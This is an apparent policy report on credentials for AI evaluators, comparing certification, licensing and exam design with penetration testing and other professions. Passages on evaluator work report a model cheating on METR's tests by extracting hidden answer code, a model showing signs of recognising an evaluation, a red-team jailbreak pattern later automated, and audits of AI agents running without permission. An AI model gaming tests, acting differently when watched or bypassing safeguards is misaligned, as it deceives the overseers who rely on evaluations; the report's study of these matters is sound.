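# Professional Credentials for People Who Evaluate AI Systems: Lessons from Penetration Testing, Clinical Research Monitoring and Sustainability Auditing

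## Who evaluates AI systems, and what kinds of credential exist

An AI evaluator is a person who tests or audits an AI system, or the safeguards its developer built around it, and reports the findings. Some evaluators work for the company that made the system, others for specialist firms, non-profit institutes or governments. The people who rely on their reports usually cannot tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, so governments and professional bodies have begun to propose credentials for evaluators. A credential is a formal statement about a practitioner, such as a certificate or an entry on a register, that the body awarding it (the issuer) expects other people to rely on. The matter became pressing in September 2026, when the leaders of six technology companies promised at the White House to work with an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump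 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### One engagement from start to finish

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that uses a large language model to summarise free-text colonoscopy reports, together with the laboratory reports on any tissue removed, and to recommend follow-up. The hospital hoped eventually to use these summaries without a person checking each one. In 2025 SoftServe, a digital consulting company, tested the application. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the test. It is one of 17 case studies from a pilot in which the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, paired organisations using AI with outside testers.

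The two sides first had to agree on the scope. The hospital named two risks: the summary might get clinical facts wrong, and the recommendation might depart from the American guidelines that the hospital follows. It also doubted the off-the-shelf program it used to score summaries automatically. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's rules, which limited the work to technical testing of the whole application. The work did not cover whether a busy doctor would notice a wrong summary.

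The hospital then gave SoftServe access to about 100 anonymised historical reports, with correct answers supplied by its own specialists, in a secure environment with strict controls on who could enter. The hospital also changed its instructions to the model so that the application listed eight key facts in a form a computer could mark. This was sensible, but it meant that SoftServe tested a slightly different version from the one the doctors would use.

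SoftServe wrote scripts that compared the eight facts and the final recommendation with the specialists' answers. It also turned the guidelines into computer code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts.

Interpreting the results took more judgement than running the scripts. Sometimes the application gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. For example, if one large polyp is enough to call for an early repeat examination, an application that miscounts the small polyps will still recommend the right date. A tester who checked only the recommendation would pass it, but the same mistake might change the recommendation for another patient. SoftServe's own code also omitted some unusual cases in the guidelines, so a mismatch between the code and the application could be the tester's error. SoftServe had designed a check on whether the specialists' answers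 were consistent with one another, but did not run it during the pilot.

The sample also limited what the test could show. Even if the application had made no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen reports, its true error rate could still have been about 3% (solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 for p, the conventional 95% bound). With 1,000 reports, the bound falls to about 0.3%. The hospital had selected its reports rather than sampling them at random, so even 3% would be an optimistic estimate for next year's patients.

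At the last stage, reporting, the hospital and SoftServe kept the results confidential. The foundation published only general lessons, such as that extracting one fact at a time worked much better than extracting all eight at once. The whole exercise took the two teams about 30 hours. Another hospital considering buying a similar tool cannot learn from the case study how often this one was wrong. If SoftServe told that hospital the tool was good, the hospital would be relying on SoftServe's skill and honesty, and a credential is supposed to be evidence of both.

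### Four kinds of work

Evaluators do rather different jobs under the same name. Capability testers measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit research organisation, did this for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The scoring decision changed the result more than twentyfold, and a less attentive tester might not have noticed that there was a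 decision to make.

Red-teamers probe a system as an adversary would, looking for harmful or unintended behaviour. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes an example from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Its experts found one attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden material on cyberattacks for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then built software to apply the pattern automatically over long exchanges. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can be bypassed, but a red-teamer who finds none may have met a strong safeguard or may have run out of time or ideas. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports on safeguards state how much effort the testers spent.

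Auditors of company practice look at how an organisation behaves, and a model's test scores are only part of their evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents at these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down. Auditors doing this work must weigh what staff say about their company's monitoring and decide which missing documents matter, and skill at breaking safeguards is of limited use for either task.

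In-house evaluators do any of these jobs for their own employer. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper that draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, points out that internal teams know their systems more deeply than outsiders do and can trace a risk back to a choice made in development. Outsiders are more independent and may bring a different view of what needs checking.

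The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical fluency, a grasp of law and policy, and experience managing risk. They thought it unlikely that any one person would be deeply expert in all three, and preferred teams of specialists. This complicates the design of credentials for individuals, because the competence a client wants to know about may be spread across a team.

### First, second and third parties

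Sources define the usual terms for an evaluator's independence differently. In the scheme that Groves and colleagues use, a company that checks its own product carries out a first-party assessment. A second-party assessor is an outsider who has a contract with the company. A third-party assessor, such as one appointed by a government, has no contract with the company. But in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), "third-party" also covers firms that companies hire to assess them. SoftServe, which worked by agreement with the hospital, was a second party under Groves and colleagues' scheme but a third party under the roadmap's usage.

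An unpaid evaluator can still be a second party on Groves and colleagues' definition, as METR was when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood that review to concern confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. It also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public material, and that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

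METR has also tested models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen, without their developers' involvement, which makes it a third party on either definition. But working this independently limits the information an evaluator can get. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and an account of incidents inside the company, and an evaluator without an agreement could not have obtained the account of incidents. Readers therefore learn little from the term "third party" unless they also know who signed a contract with whom, who paid, and what the evaluator could see.

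### The kinds of credential

Suppose Helen Marsh is an evaluator at Fenwick Testing, a firm of ten people, and a hospital asks the firm to test a tool like the one in Singapore. Helen could hold several credentials, and the hospital would learn something quite different from each.

An evaluator who has taken a three-day course on testing language models may receive a training certificate from the course provider. The certificate shows that she completed the course, but not how much she learned.

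Certification means that an issuer has found that Helen met set requirements, usually including an examination. People often don't distinguish it from a training certificate. The UK government, for example, describes professional certification as a chance to develop one's knowledge and suggests that accredited trainers might deliver it. A hospital that reads "certified" on Helen's CV therefore has to find out whether anyone tested her.

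A professional body might also enter Helen on a register, after reviewing her skills and experience and having her agree to a code of conduct. Unlike an examination result, which records one day's performance, registration is ongoing, and the body can end it by striking her off. A chartered title, such as chartered surveyor, works in much the same way, but people outside the profession may not use it. BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, leads a consortium that is writing a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI, and considers a register the likely way for them to show that they follow it.

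Accreditation applies to organisations. An accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assesses whether an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify. Fenwick could seek accreditation as a testing firm, as firms in Singapore can under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The issuer that examined Helen could also seek accreditation, but this would be only indirect evidence of her competence, because the accreditation body would have assessed the issuer and not her.

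A licence is legal permission to practise. A dentist who works without one breaks the law. If the law required a licence for testing medical AI, the hospital could not hire Helen to do it until she had one. The hospital is free to ignore every other credential discussed here.

None of these means that the hospital's tool is safe. This is easy to misunderstand because people use the word "certification" for several different things. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international group of experts, defines it as something that can apply to an organisation, its personnel, its systems or its products. The UK government distinguishes between these more carefully. It considers certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use (such as a method for auditing bias) and accrediting firms, but it does not plan to certify AI products.

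The separation matters because each statement can be true while the others are false. Fenwick may deserve its accreditation and still send a trainee to the hospital. Helen may be excellent and still miss a fault when she has 30 hours and 100 reports. The tool may pass every test and then behave differently a month later, when the hospital rewrites its instructions. A certificate for the tool would need a rule for such changes, but Helen's certificate would be unaffected.

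### How many people do this work

The fullest estimates of the field's size are for the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) estimates that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance there in 2024. "Assurance" here means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. The firms employed about 12,500 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of what they bought in).

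These figures describe a market and are not a count of evaluators. Only 84 of the firms specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that also sell assurance, and 33 are adopters of AI that do the work in-house. They supply advice, training and software tools as well as testing. But DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services. The number of people in Britain who personally test or audit AI systems is probably well below 12,500, but nobody seems to have counted them. An earlier government study, in 2023, found only 17 specialist firms, so that part of the market is young.

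### Three professions to compare

Penetration testers break into a client's computer systems, with permission, and report the weaknesses they used. A client that receives a short report can rarely tell whether its systems are secure or the tester gave up early.

Clinical research monitors check hospitals and clinics that run medical trials, usually for the company sponsoring the trial. They look at whether staff follow the trial's plan, protect the patients and report data that match the medical records.

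Sustainability auditors check factories, or companies' environmental and labour records, against a published standard or a buyer's code of conduct. The retailer or investor who relies on the audit may never see the factory.

Penetration testers, clinical research monitors and sustainability auditors all check systems that belong to somebody else, for clients who cannot easily judge the quality of the work. SoftServe was in the same position at the hospital. These fields have already tried examinations, courses and supervision, and their experience suggests where a credential for AI evaluators might help. It also suggests where people might meet the credential's requirements without achieving their purpose, or where the credential might be shaped by the interests of those who sell it.

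AI evaluation differs from these other fields in that the system being tested sometimes shows signs of recognising the test. Factory managers can tidy up before an inspection, but their machines cannot detect one. OpenAI describes an evaluation in which Apollo, an outside testing organisation, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an evaluation in 52% of those trials, against none in the comparison trials. An evaluator then has to judge whether the model would have behaved the same way if it had suspected nothing. Penetration testers, trial monitors and factory auditors have had little reason to develop a method for that.

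## What a credential tells the person relying on it

Helen Marsh knows roughly how careful she is, but the hospital that wants Fenwick Testing to check its AI tool does not. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to show how this difference in knowledge can ruin a market in which everybody would gain from trading.

In his example the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car should sell. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars must sell at one price, p. Only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them, and so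 no car sells at any price.

Careful evaluations take longer than careless ones. If hospitals cannot tell them apart, they will pay the same rate for both, and careful evaluators will gradually leave for other work. Real markets seldom disappear entirely, but the same process still pushes quality down.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees and brand names depend on the buyer eventually discovering the quality of what they bought. A car's owner learns its quality by driving it, but a hospital may not notice for years that an evaluator missed a fault in an AI system. Credentials therefore matter more in AI evaluation than in the car trade, but they only work if the certifying body is credible, as Akerlof remarked of schools.

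### Signals and minimum standards

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how people can show their ability by doing something that would cost a less able person more. Suppose a certificate lets an evaluator earn an extra £6,000. Helen would spend £2,000 in fees and time on the examination, while someone without her skills would need months of preparation costing £9,000. Only Helen would gain by taking it, so the hospital can infer from her certificate that she is competent, even if the preparation taught her nothing. If the examination were replaced by a three-day course that cost everybody £2,000, both would take it, and the hospital would learn only that each had £2,000 to spend.

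A government can also keep the worst sellers out of the market. Leland examined this in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), and Akerlof's cars show why it might work. Suppose the law bans every car of quality below 2/3. The average remaining car has quality 4/3 and is worth 2 to a buyer, which is just enough to satisfy the owner of the best car, so banning the worst third of the cars allows the other two-thirds to trade. But a buyer who would happily have taken a bad car at a low price can no longer get one. The standard can also easily be too high. A ban on everything below 1.5 would keep the market open too, but only for a quarter of the cars.

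Leland found that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, but that a profession which sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Members who already meet the standard gain from having fewer rivals. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, but rejected Leland's stronger conclusion that licensing would always be desirable. That conclusion depends on a particular assumption about suppliers' costs. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps. Certification can give buyers similar information and still let them hire someone cheaper who has no certificate.

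### The chance that a certified person is competent

The ban on bad cars assumed an inspector who never makes mistakes. Examiners do make mistakes, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much these matter. Let b be the share of candidates who are competent, s the share of competent candidates who pass, and f the false-pass rate, which is the share of the other candidates who pass. Then

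P(competent, given certified) = b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

The numerator is the number of competent people who pass, and the denominator is the total number who pass. Suppose 1,000 people take an examination, 400 of them are competent, and 90% of the competent people pass. The table gives the results for three false-pass rates.

| False-pass rate | Competent people who pass | Others who pass | Share of holders who are competent |
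|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 360 | 120 | 75% |
| 60% | 360 | 360 | 50% |
| 90% | 360 | 540 | 40% |

With a false-pass rate of 20%, the hospital can be 75% confident that a certified evaluator is competent, compared with 40% for a candidate picked at random. If the answers leak and the false-pass rate rises to 60%, its confidence should fall to 50%. The risk is real. Material on the examinations of CREST, a British body that certifies penetration testers, appeared online in 2020. At a false-pass rate of 90%, the certificate carries no information, because competent and incompetent candidates are equally likely to have one. The certificate looks the same in each case, so the hospital cannot tell from Helen's copy which row of the table applies.

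Odds are often easier to work with. The odds that a holder is competent equal the odds that a candidate is competent, multiplied by s/f. Here the starting odds are 2 to 3 and s/f is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the odds for a holder are 3 to 1. The ratio s/f depends on the examination, and the starting odds depend on who chooses to take it.

How much a credential tells you depends heavily on the share of candidates who are competent. If only 10% were competent, only a third of the people who passed the same examination would be. If 80% were competent, the figure would be 95%. A credential that experienced evaluators ignore and beginners collect could therefore deserve little trust even if the examination were good, and some people already worry that a certificate in this field may mark its holder as a novice. Spence's argument works in the opposite direction. If incompetent people expect to waste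 their money, fewer of them apply, which raises b before the examination takes place.

Resits make a credential less reliable. Suppose each attempt is independent and everyone who fails tries again, up to three attempts in all. Nearly every competent candidate now passes, but so do 49% of the others (1 − 0.8³), and the share of holders who are competent drops from 75% to 58%. An issuer could publish an accurate false-pass rate for a single sitting and still lead buyers to greatly overestimate that share.

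A second credential helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If Helen passes two examinations of this quality and their errors are independent, the odds that she is competent rise from 3:1 to 13.5:1, a probability of 93%. If both issuers draw on the same bank of leaked questions, the second certificate may add almost no evidence of her competence.

### When a credential is worth having

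The formula implies that an examination is useful only if s is well above f. A high failure rate doesn't show that it is. An examination that failed 70% of competent candidates and 70% of the others would be hard, but the result wouldn't help the hospital tell which candidates were competent.

The issuer decides how strict to be, and buyers cannot easily observe its choice, so the issuer must also gain by being strict. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out when fear for its reputation will lead a product certifier to resist bribes.

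Suppose each seller has one item, worth anything from £0 to £1,000 to buyers, with every value equally likely. A certifier charges £300 and spends £100 on each inspection. Sellers whose items are worth more than £600 buy a certificate, and the rest sell without one for £300, the average value of the uncertified items. Since 40% of sellers buy a certificate, the certifier's profit averages £80 per seller across all sellers. A seller with a worthless item wants a false certificate of the highest quality. It would raise his price from £300 to £1,000, so he will pay a bribe of up to £700. Bribes often take awkward forms, such as extra consulting work, so suppose a £700 bribe is worth only £350 to the certifier. The certifier will refuse it if exposure would cost at least £350 in future business, which is about 4.4 times its average profit per seller.

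In general, measuring money in units of the best item's value, honesty survives if

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

Here p is the fee, c the cost of an inspection, λ the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the certifier, and δ the weight the certifier gives to money from the next seller relative to money from this one. The left side is the bribe and the right side is the value of staying honest. With the figures above, δ must be at least 0.81. If a rival took half the customers, δ would have to be about 0.90. Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose, and that it is easier to sustain when one certifier serves the whole market than when certifiers compete.

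Buyers in this model always discover a false certificate once they have used the product, and they never trust the certifier again. That assumption is much too optimistic for AI evaluators. If buyers discovered only one false certificate in ten, the future business at stake would have to be worth about 44 times the average profit per seller instead of 4.4. An examining body probably won't take bribes from candidates. It is more likely to be tempted to make its examination easier, which would attract more candidates and their fees without anyone behaving corruptly.

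The people who hold a credential may not press for accuracy either. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) combines a model with experiments on two competing sellers. When their products were close substitutes, the sellers made higher profits if certification was inaccurate than if it was accurate, because mistaken grades made similar products look different and so weakened price competition. The result concerns products, but it might well apply to two evaluators of similar ability.

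Finally, the buyer has to know what the examiners tested, because the rates s and f always refer to a particular skill. Suppose Helen's examination tested getting chatbots to produce forbidden material. It might separate good red-teamers from bad ones very well but be useless for identifying people who can check medical summaries against a specialist's answers. For that second skill, s and f could be equal, and the hospital would be back at 40%. A published syllabus, pass mark and pass rate would help the hospital judge the credential.

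Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier is less exposed to capture when it reveals less precise information, because cruder grades limit the bribes that sellers will find worth paying. Their argument supports reporting a pass instead of an exact score, but it doesn't justify hiding what the examination covers.

### The UK government's six lessons

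The British government approached the same question by asking people in older fields. Early in 2023 its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) spoke to experts in cybersecurity, aerospace, sustainability, nuclear safety, bioethics and medical devices about what had worked in certification and what had failed. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) sets out the results:

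1. Context matters. Principles, standards and methods of assessment have to develop before certification can be effective.
2. Certification needs a broad community with the right skills, including among the people who build the systems.
3. Schemes must balance robustness with flexibility.
4. Effective schemes are transparent, adaptable and interoperable (usable across borders and alongside other schemes).
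5. Schemes need the views of many groups, especially consumers and the people affected.
6. Continual monitoring and evaluation can manage complexity.

Examiners cannot reliably separate competent evaluators from the rest while experts disagree about what a competent evaluation looks like. Certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature in the sectors CDEI looked at, and in 2023 several of the relevant AI standards were still drafts. CDEI still suggested starting the discussion early so that the certification model could develop alongside the standards.

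CDEI warned of a "race to the bottom" in which low-quality certificates also destroy trust in the good ones. It recommended grievance procedures and removing certification bodies that perform badly. Removal would strengthen the right side of Strausz's inequality, because a removed body loses its future fees. However, none of the six lessons covers who pays the issuer. This is a serious gap because, in Strausz's model, whether the certifier stays honest depends largely on the fee.

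CDEI was strongest on what the buyer knows. It reported that good sustainability schemes publish their goals, definitions, methods and results in a usable form, and that some schemes failed because users did not recognise them. It also observed that more detailed certifications tend to go out of date sooner, which is a useful addition because the Bayes calculation leaves out time. But its six lessons are general enough that a poor scheme could claim to follow them all. CDEI mentioned false positives but did not ask issuers to measure how often they occur.

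### Capture and box-ticking

Capture happens when a credential or audit starts to favour the interests of the people it is meant to check, or of the people who sell it. Economists from two traditions describe different forms of it.

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now identify him with the phrase "regulatory capture", but he never used it in the article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of his main examples was occupational licences, which keep newcomers out. He expected every occupation with enough political power to seek such a barrier, but his statistics gave this only modest support. He used the size of 11 occupations and their concentration in cities to try to predict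 when American states had begun to license them. All nine statistically significant results had the sign he expected, but more than half of the results were not significant.

Strausz uses the word more narrowly, for a certifier who accepts payment for a favourable verdict. He mentions a German laboratory that ran 40,000 unsound tests for BSE (mad cow disease), after which the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. He also mentions Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly in return for lucrative contracts for other work.

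The kind of capture Strausz describes raises f, because more people pass who should not. The damage Stigler describes is harder to see in the formula. Suppose established evaluators persuade the issuer to demand expensive qualifications that have little to do with the work, and that these halve both pass rates, to 45% for competent candidates and 10% for the others. Of 1,000 candidates, 180 competent people and 60 others now pass. As before, 75% of holders are competent, so a hospital that looks only at this percentage will not notice the change. But there are half as many certified people to hire, and 220 competent candidates fail to qualify, compared with 40 under the original examination.

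Stigler's theory also gives a reason to doubt that AI evaluators could obtain such a barrier by themselves. He expected a small occupation to struggle to win a licence if it works for a single industry with few employers, because those employers can organise against it. People who test the most advanced models fit this description fairly well. Capture seems more likely to come from the AI developers who hire them than from the evaluators' own profession.

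Box-ticking means meeting a requirement's form without achieving its purpose. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1997), the classic account, describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Organisations had to become auditable, so they adopted measures that an auditor could check. The London School of Economics, where Power worked, gives the example of value-for-money audits, which were supposed to make public bodies focus on outcomes and whether policies worked, but in practice drew their attention to measurable outputs and cost.

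In a credential, this effect pushes s and f closer together. Suppose examiners want evaluators who understand the limits of their own tests, so they award marks for a section headed "Limitations" in a written report. At first this may separate candidates fairly well. Then training companies notice and teach every candidate to write the section, and the false-pass rate rises towards the pass rate of competent candidates. Some good evaluators who explain the limits elsewhere in the report may lose marks, which lowers s. This can happen without any bribery, and an auditor who checked the examination papers would find nothing wrong.

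Power's book describes a tendency without estimating how common it is. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses criticisms that the book concentrated on the UK, picked its cases from places where auditing had already taken hold, and offered no theory of why the effects persist. The book is good evidence that a credential for AI evaluators can become a box-ticking exercise, but it gives no basis for assuming that this must happen.

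### Evidence that licensing raises quality

The best evidence in favour of credentials comes from childbirth in the United States a century ago. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the years 1900 to 1940, during which 22 states required midwives to hold a licence. Before these laws, anybody could practise as a midwife. At the start of this period, most women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, so a death was fairly directly connected to one person's work.

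The researchers compared changes in maternal deaths in states that introduced licences with changes over the same years in states that did not. This removes the effect of fixed differences between states and of shocks that hit the whole country. They also allowed for population, other health laws, water and milk quality, and separate trends in each state. Licensing was associated with a 7% to 8% fall in maternal deaths, or roughly 47 fewer per 100,000 live births, compared with an average of 648. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the whole effect fell on their patients, those women's death rate dropped by about 18%.

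Anderson and colleagues tested whether better hygiene among doctors and midwives, rather than the midwifery laws, could explain the fall in maternal deaths. Better hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, but they found no sign that the laws explained changes in those deaths. Maternal deaths also did not fall significantly in the year before a law took effect.

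It is less clear which part of licensing saved lives. California required a midwife to graduate from a recognised school and pass an examination. Mississippi required neither, and judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Several states also banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs. The 7% to 8% figure is an average over all these rules, so it doesn't measure the benefit of an examination alone.

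Results for other occupations are mostly less encouraging. In a study of US Air Force recruits cited by Anderson and colleagues, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, although basic dental work cost more where the rules were strict.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses much more detailed data from an American website where householders request quotes from plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. A tradesperson could upload proof of a licence, and the website displayed a badge once its staff had checked it, typically six days later. The delay was as good as random, so the researchers could compare bids by the same person just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no significant change in the chance of being hired, though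 they could not rule out an effect of about one percentage point. A tradesperson's first customer review raised that chance, which averaged 7%, by 2.8 percentage points.

A separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for work on their home supports the same conclusion. Fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person, and 37% did not know whether the law required a licence for the job.

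A licence might still protect customers who never check it, by keeping bad tradespeople out. So Farronato and colleagues also scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation. An increase of one standard deviation in strictness was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes and 3.2% higher final prices, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again. That increase is roughly the difference between the rules for pest controllers in Oregon, who must be 18, pay $206 and pass two examinations, and those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who must be 22, pay $737, pass two examinations and have five years' experience. The 2024 version of the paper reports the same pattern and some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, which analyses 21 million observations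 from a home-services marketplace, reports a much larger effect on supply. Tradespeople accepted 25% fewer of the sales leads the platform offered them when a task required a licence.

These findings are compatible with the midwifery results. Farronato and colleagues measured quality by customer satisfaction. They acknowledge that customers may not notice a hidden danger and that their data might miss rare but very serious mistakes. Anderson and colleagues counted deaths, which do not go unnoticed. The midwifery laws also introduced regulation where there had been none, whereas the data on tradespeople mostly compare mild rules with stricter ones.

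AI evaluation resembles midwifery in that the client cannot judge the work and a mistake can do serious harm. Customer reviews are a poor substitute for a credential, because a hospital can report that its evaluator was punctual and wrote clearly but not that she missed a fault. However, the states that licensed midwives already knew that simple practices saved lives, such as keeping clean and calling a doctor when labour went wrong. AI evaluators have far less settled knowledge of that kind for an examiner to test.

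Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends heavily on the false-pass rate. Suppose a certified evaluator charges the hospital £2,000 more than an average candidate would. With the original examination, the certificate raises the chance of getting a competent person from 40% to 75%, so the hospital should pay if a competent evaluation is worth at least about £5,700 more to it than an incompetent one (£2,000 divided by 0.35). After the answers leak, the certificate adds only ten percentage points, and the hospital should pay only if the difference is worth at least £20,000. If the certificate is voluntary, each buyer can make this calculation, and a florist testing a customer chatbot may reasonably decide to hire someone uncertified. If a licence were required, the florist would have to pay as well, and the 40 competent candidates who failed the examination could not work as evaluators.

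## The examination: penetration testing

Penetration testers have taken examinations for about two decades, and British government departments came to rely on the results. Clients still complained about much of the work they bought, and the 2020 CREST leak cast doubt on the examinations.

### How an issuer builds an examination

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard that accreditation bodies use to judge organizations that certify people. ISO (2026) published the third edition in March 2026, and accredited organizations have 36 months to switch to it, according to IAS (2026), an American accreditation body. ISO's *How to develop schemes for the certification of persons* (2016) explains the previous edition's rules on building examinations, and ISO (2025) kept them almost unchanged in its draft of the new one.

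The issuer starts with a job-task analysis, a structured study of what practitioners do. It can interview or survey them, run focus groups, or watch them work. It lists the knowledge and skills that each task requires. Experts have to take part, and no single interest group may dominate.

The issuer then draws up a blueprint that sets the share of marks for each subject. The standard does not prescribe a formula. One simple approach is to multiply the time practitioners spend on each task by the harm they could do by getting it wrong. The figures below are invented.

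| Task | Share of working time | Harm if done badly (1 to 3) | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing scope and permissions | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Finding weaknesses | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Exploiting them | 20% | 2 | 17% |
| Reporting | 20% | 3 | 25% |

Half the marks of the exam go to scoping and reporting. If the issuer had asked testers only about their tools, it would probably have given nearly all the marks to finding and exploiting weaknesses.

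The form of the examination should depend on the skill being tested. ISO's example is typing speed, which calls for a practical test. Written questions cost little and can cover many topics in an hour. Practical tasks show whether candidates can do the work, and an examiner who has planted the weaknesses (fault seeding) knows what there is to find.

The draft standard required valid and comparable pass decisions but named no method for reaching them. The NCCA, an American body that accredits certification programmes, has separate standards for setting pass marks, for reliability and for equating, which means adjusting scores so that different versions of an examination are equally hard to pass (NCCA, 2016).

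One common way to set the pass mark is the Angoff method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent. Each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would get each question right. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each question. The following example has three judges and five tasks worth one mark each.

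| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a system that the tester has no permission to touch | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Recognise software with a known flaw | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Exploit a flaw in a database by hand | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Combine two minor flaws to take control of a server | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Explain the underlying cause to a manager | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
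| Total | 3.30 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 3.30 |

The pass mark is 3.3 out of 5, or 66%, and it depends on how hard the questions are. If the issuer replaced the first task with one that a barely competent tester would manage only half the time, the pass mark would drop to 58%. With a fixed pass mark of 70%, the exam would be harder to pass whenever the issuer wrote harder questions.

The method depends heavily on the judges. Judge B alone would have set the mark at 72% and Judge C at 60%. With that much disagreement, another panel of three could easily have set a mark three or four points higher or lower, and halving the uncertainty would take about twelve judges. In practice, judges usually revise their estimates after discussing them and seeing how real candidates performed. But they also need a shared idea of what a barely competent practitioner can do. Judges for an AI evaluators' examination would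 have to agree, for example, on whether such a person should notice that a model had cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tested it.

Finally, the issuer checks reliability, meaning how consistent scores are between sittings, exam versions and examiners. Statisticians express it as a number r between 0 and 1. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of all the scores multiplied by √(1 − r). If the standard deviation is 10 points and r is 0.84, the typical error is 4 points, and a candidate whose true level is 62 has a 16% chance of reaching a pass mark of 66. If r is 0.64, the typical error is 6 points and the chance is 25%.

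If the issuer raised the pass mark to 70 in the more reliable examination, the weaker candidate's chance of passing would fall to about 2%. But a competent candidate whose true level is 70 would pass only half the time, compared with 84% before. Raising the pass mark lets fewer weak candidates through but fails more competent ones, whereas making the examination more reliable reduces both kinds of mistake.

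Reliability is harder to achieve in a practical examination, because a few long tasks sample less of a candidate's ability than a hundred short questions, so good practical examinations are long and expensive. If a two-hour practical had a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula for lengthening a test implies that it would need about eight hours of similar tasks to reach 0.8.

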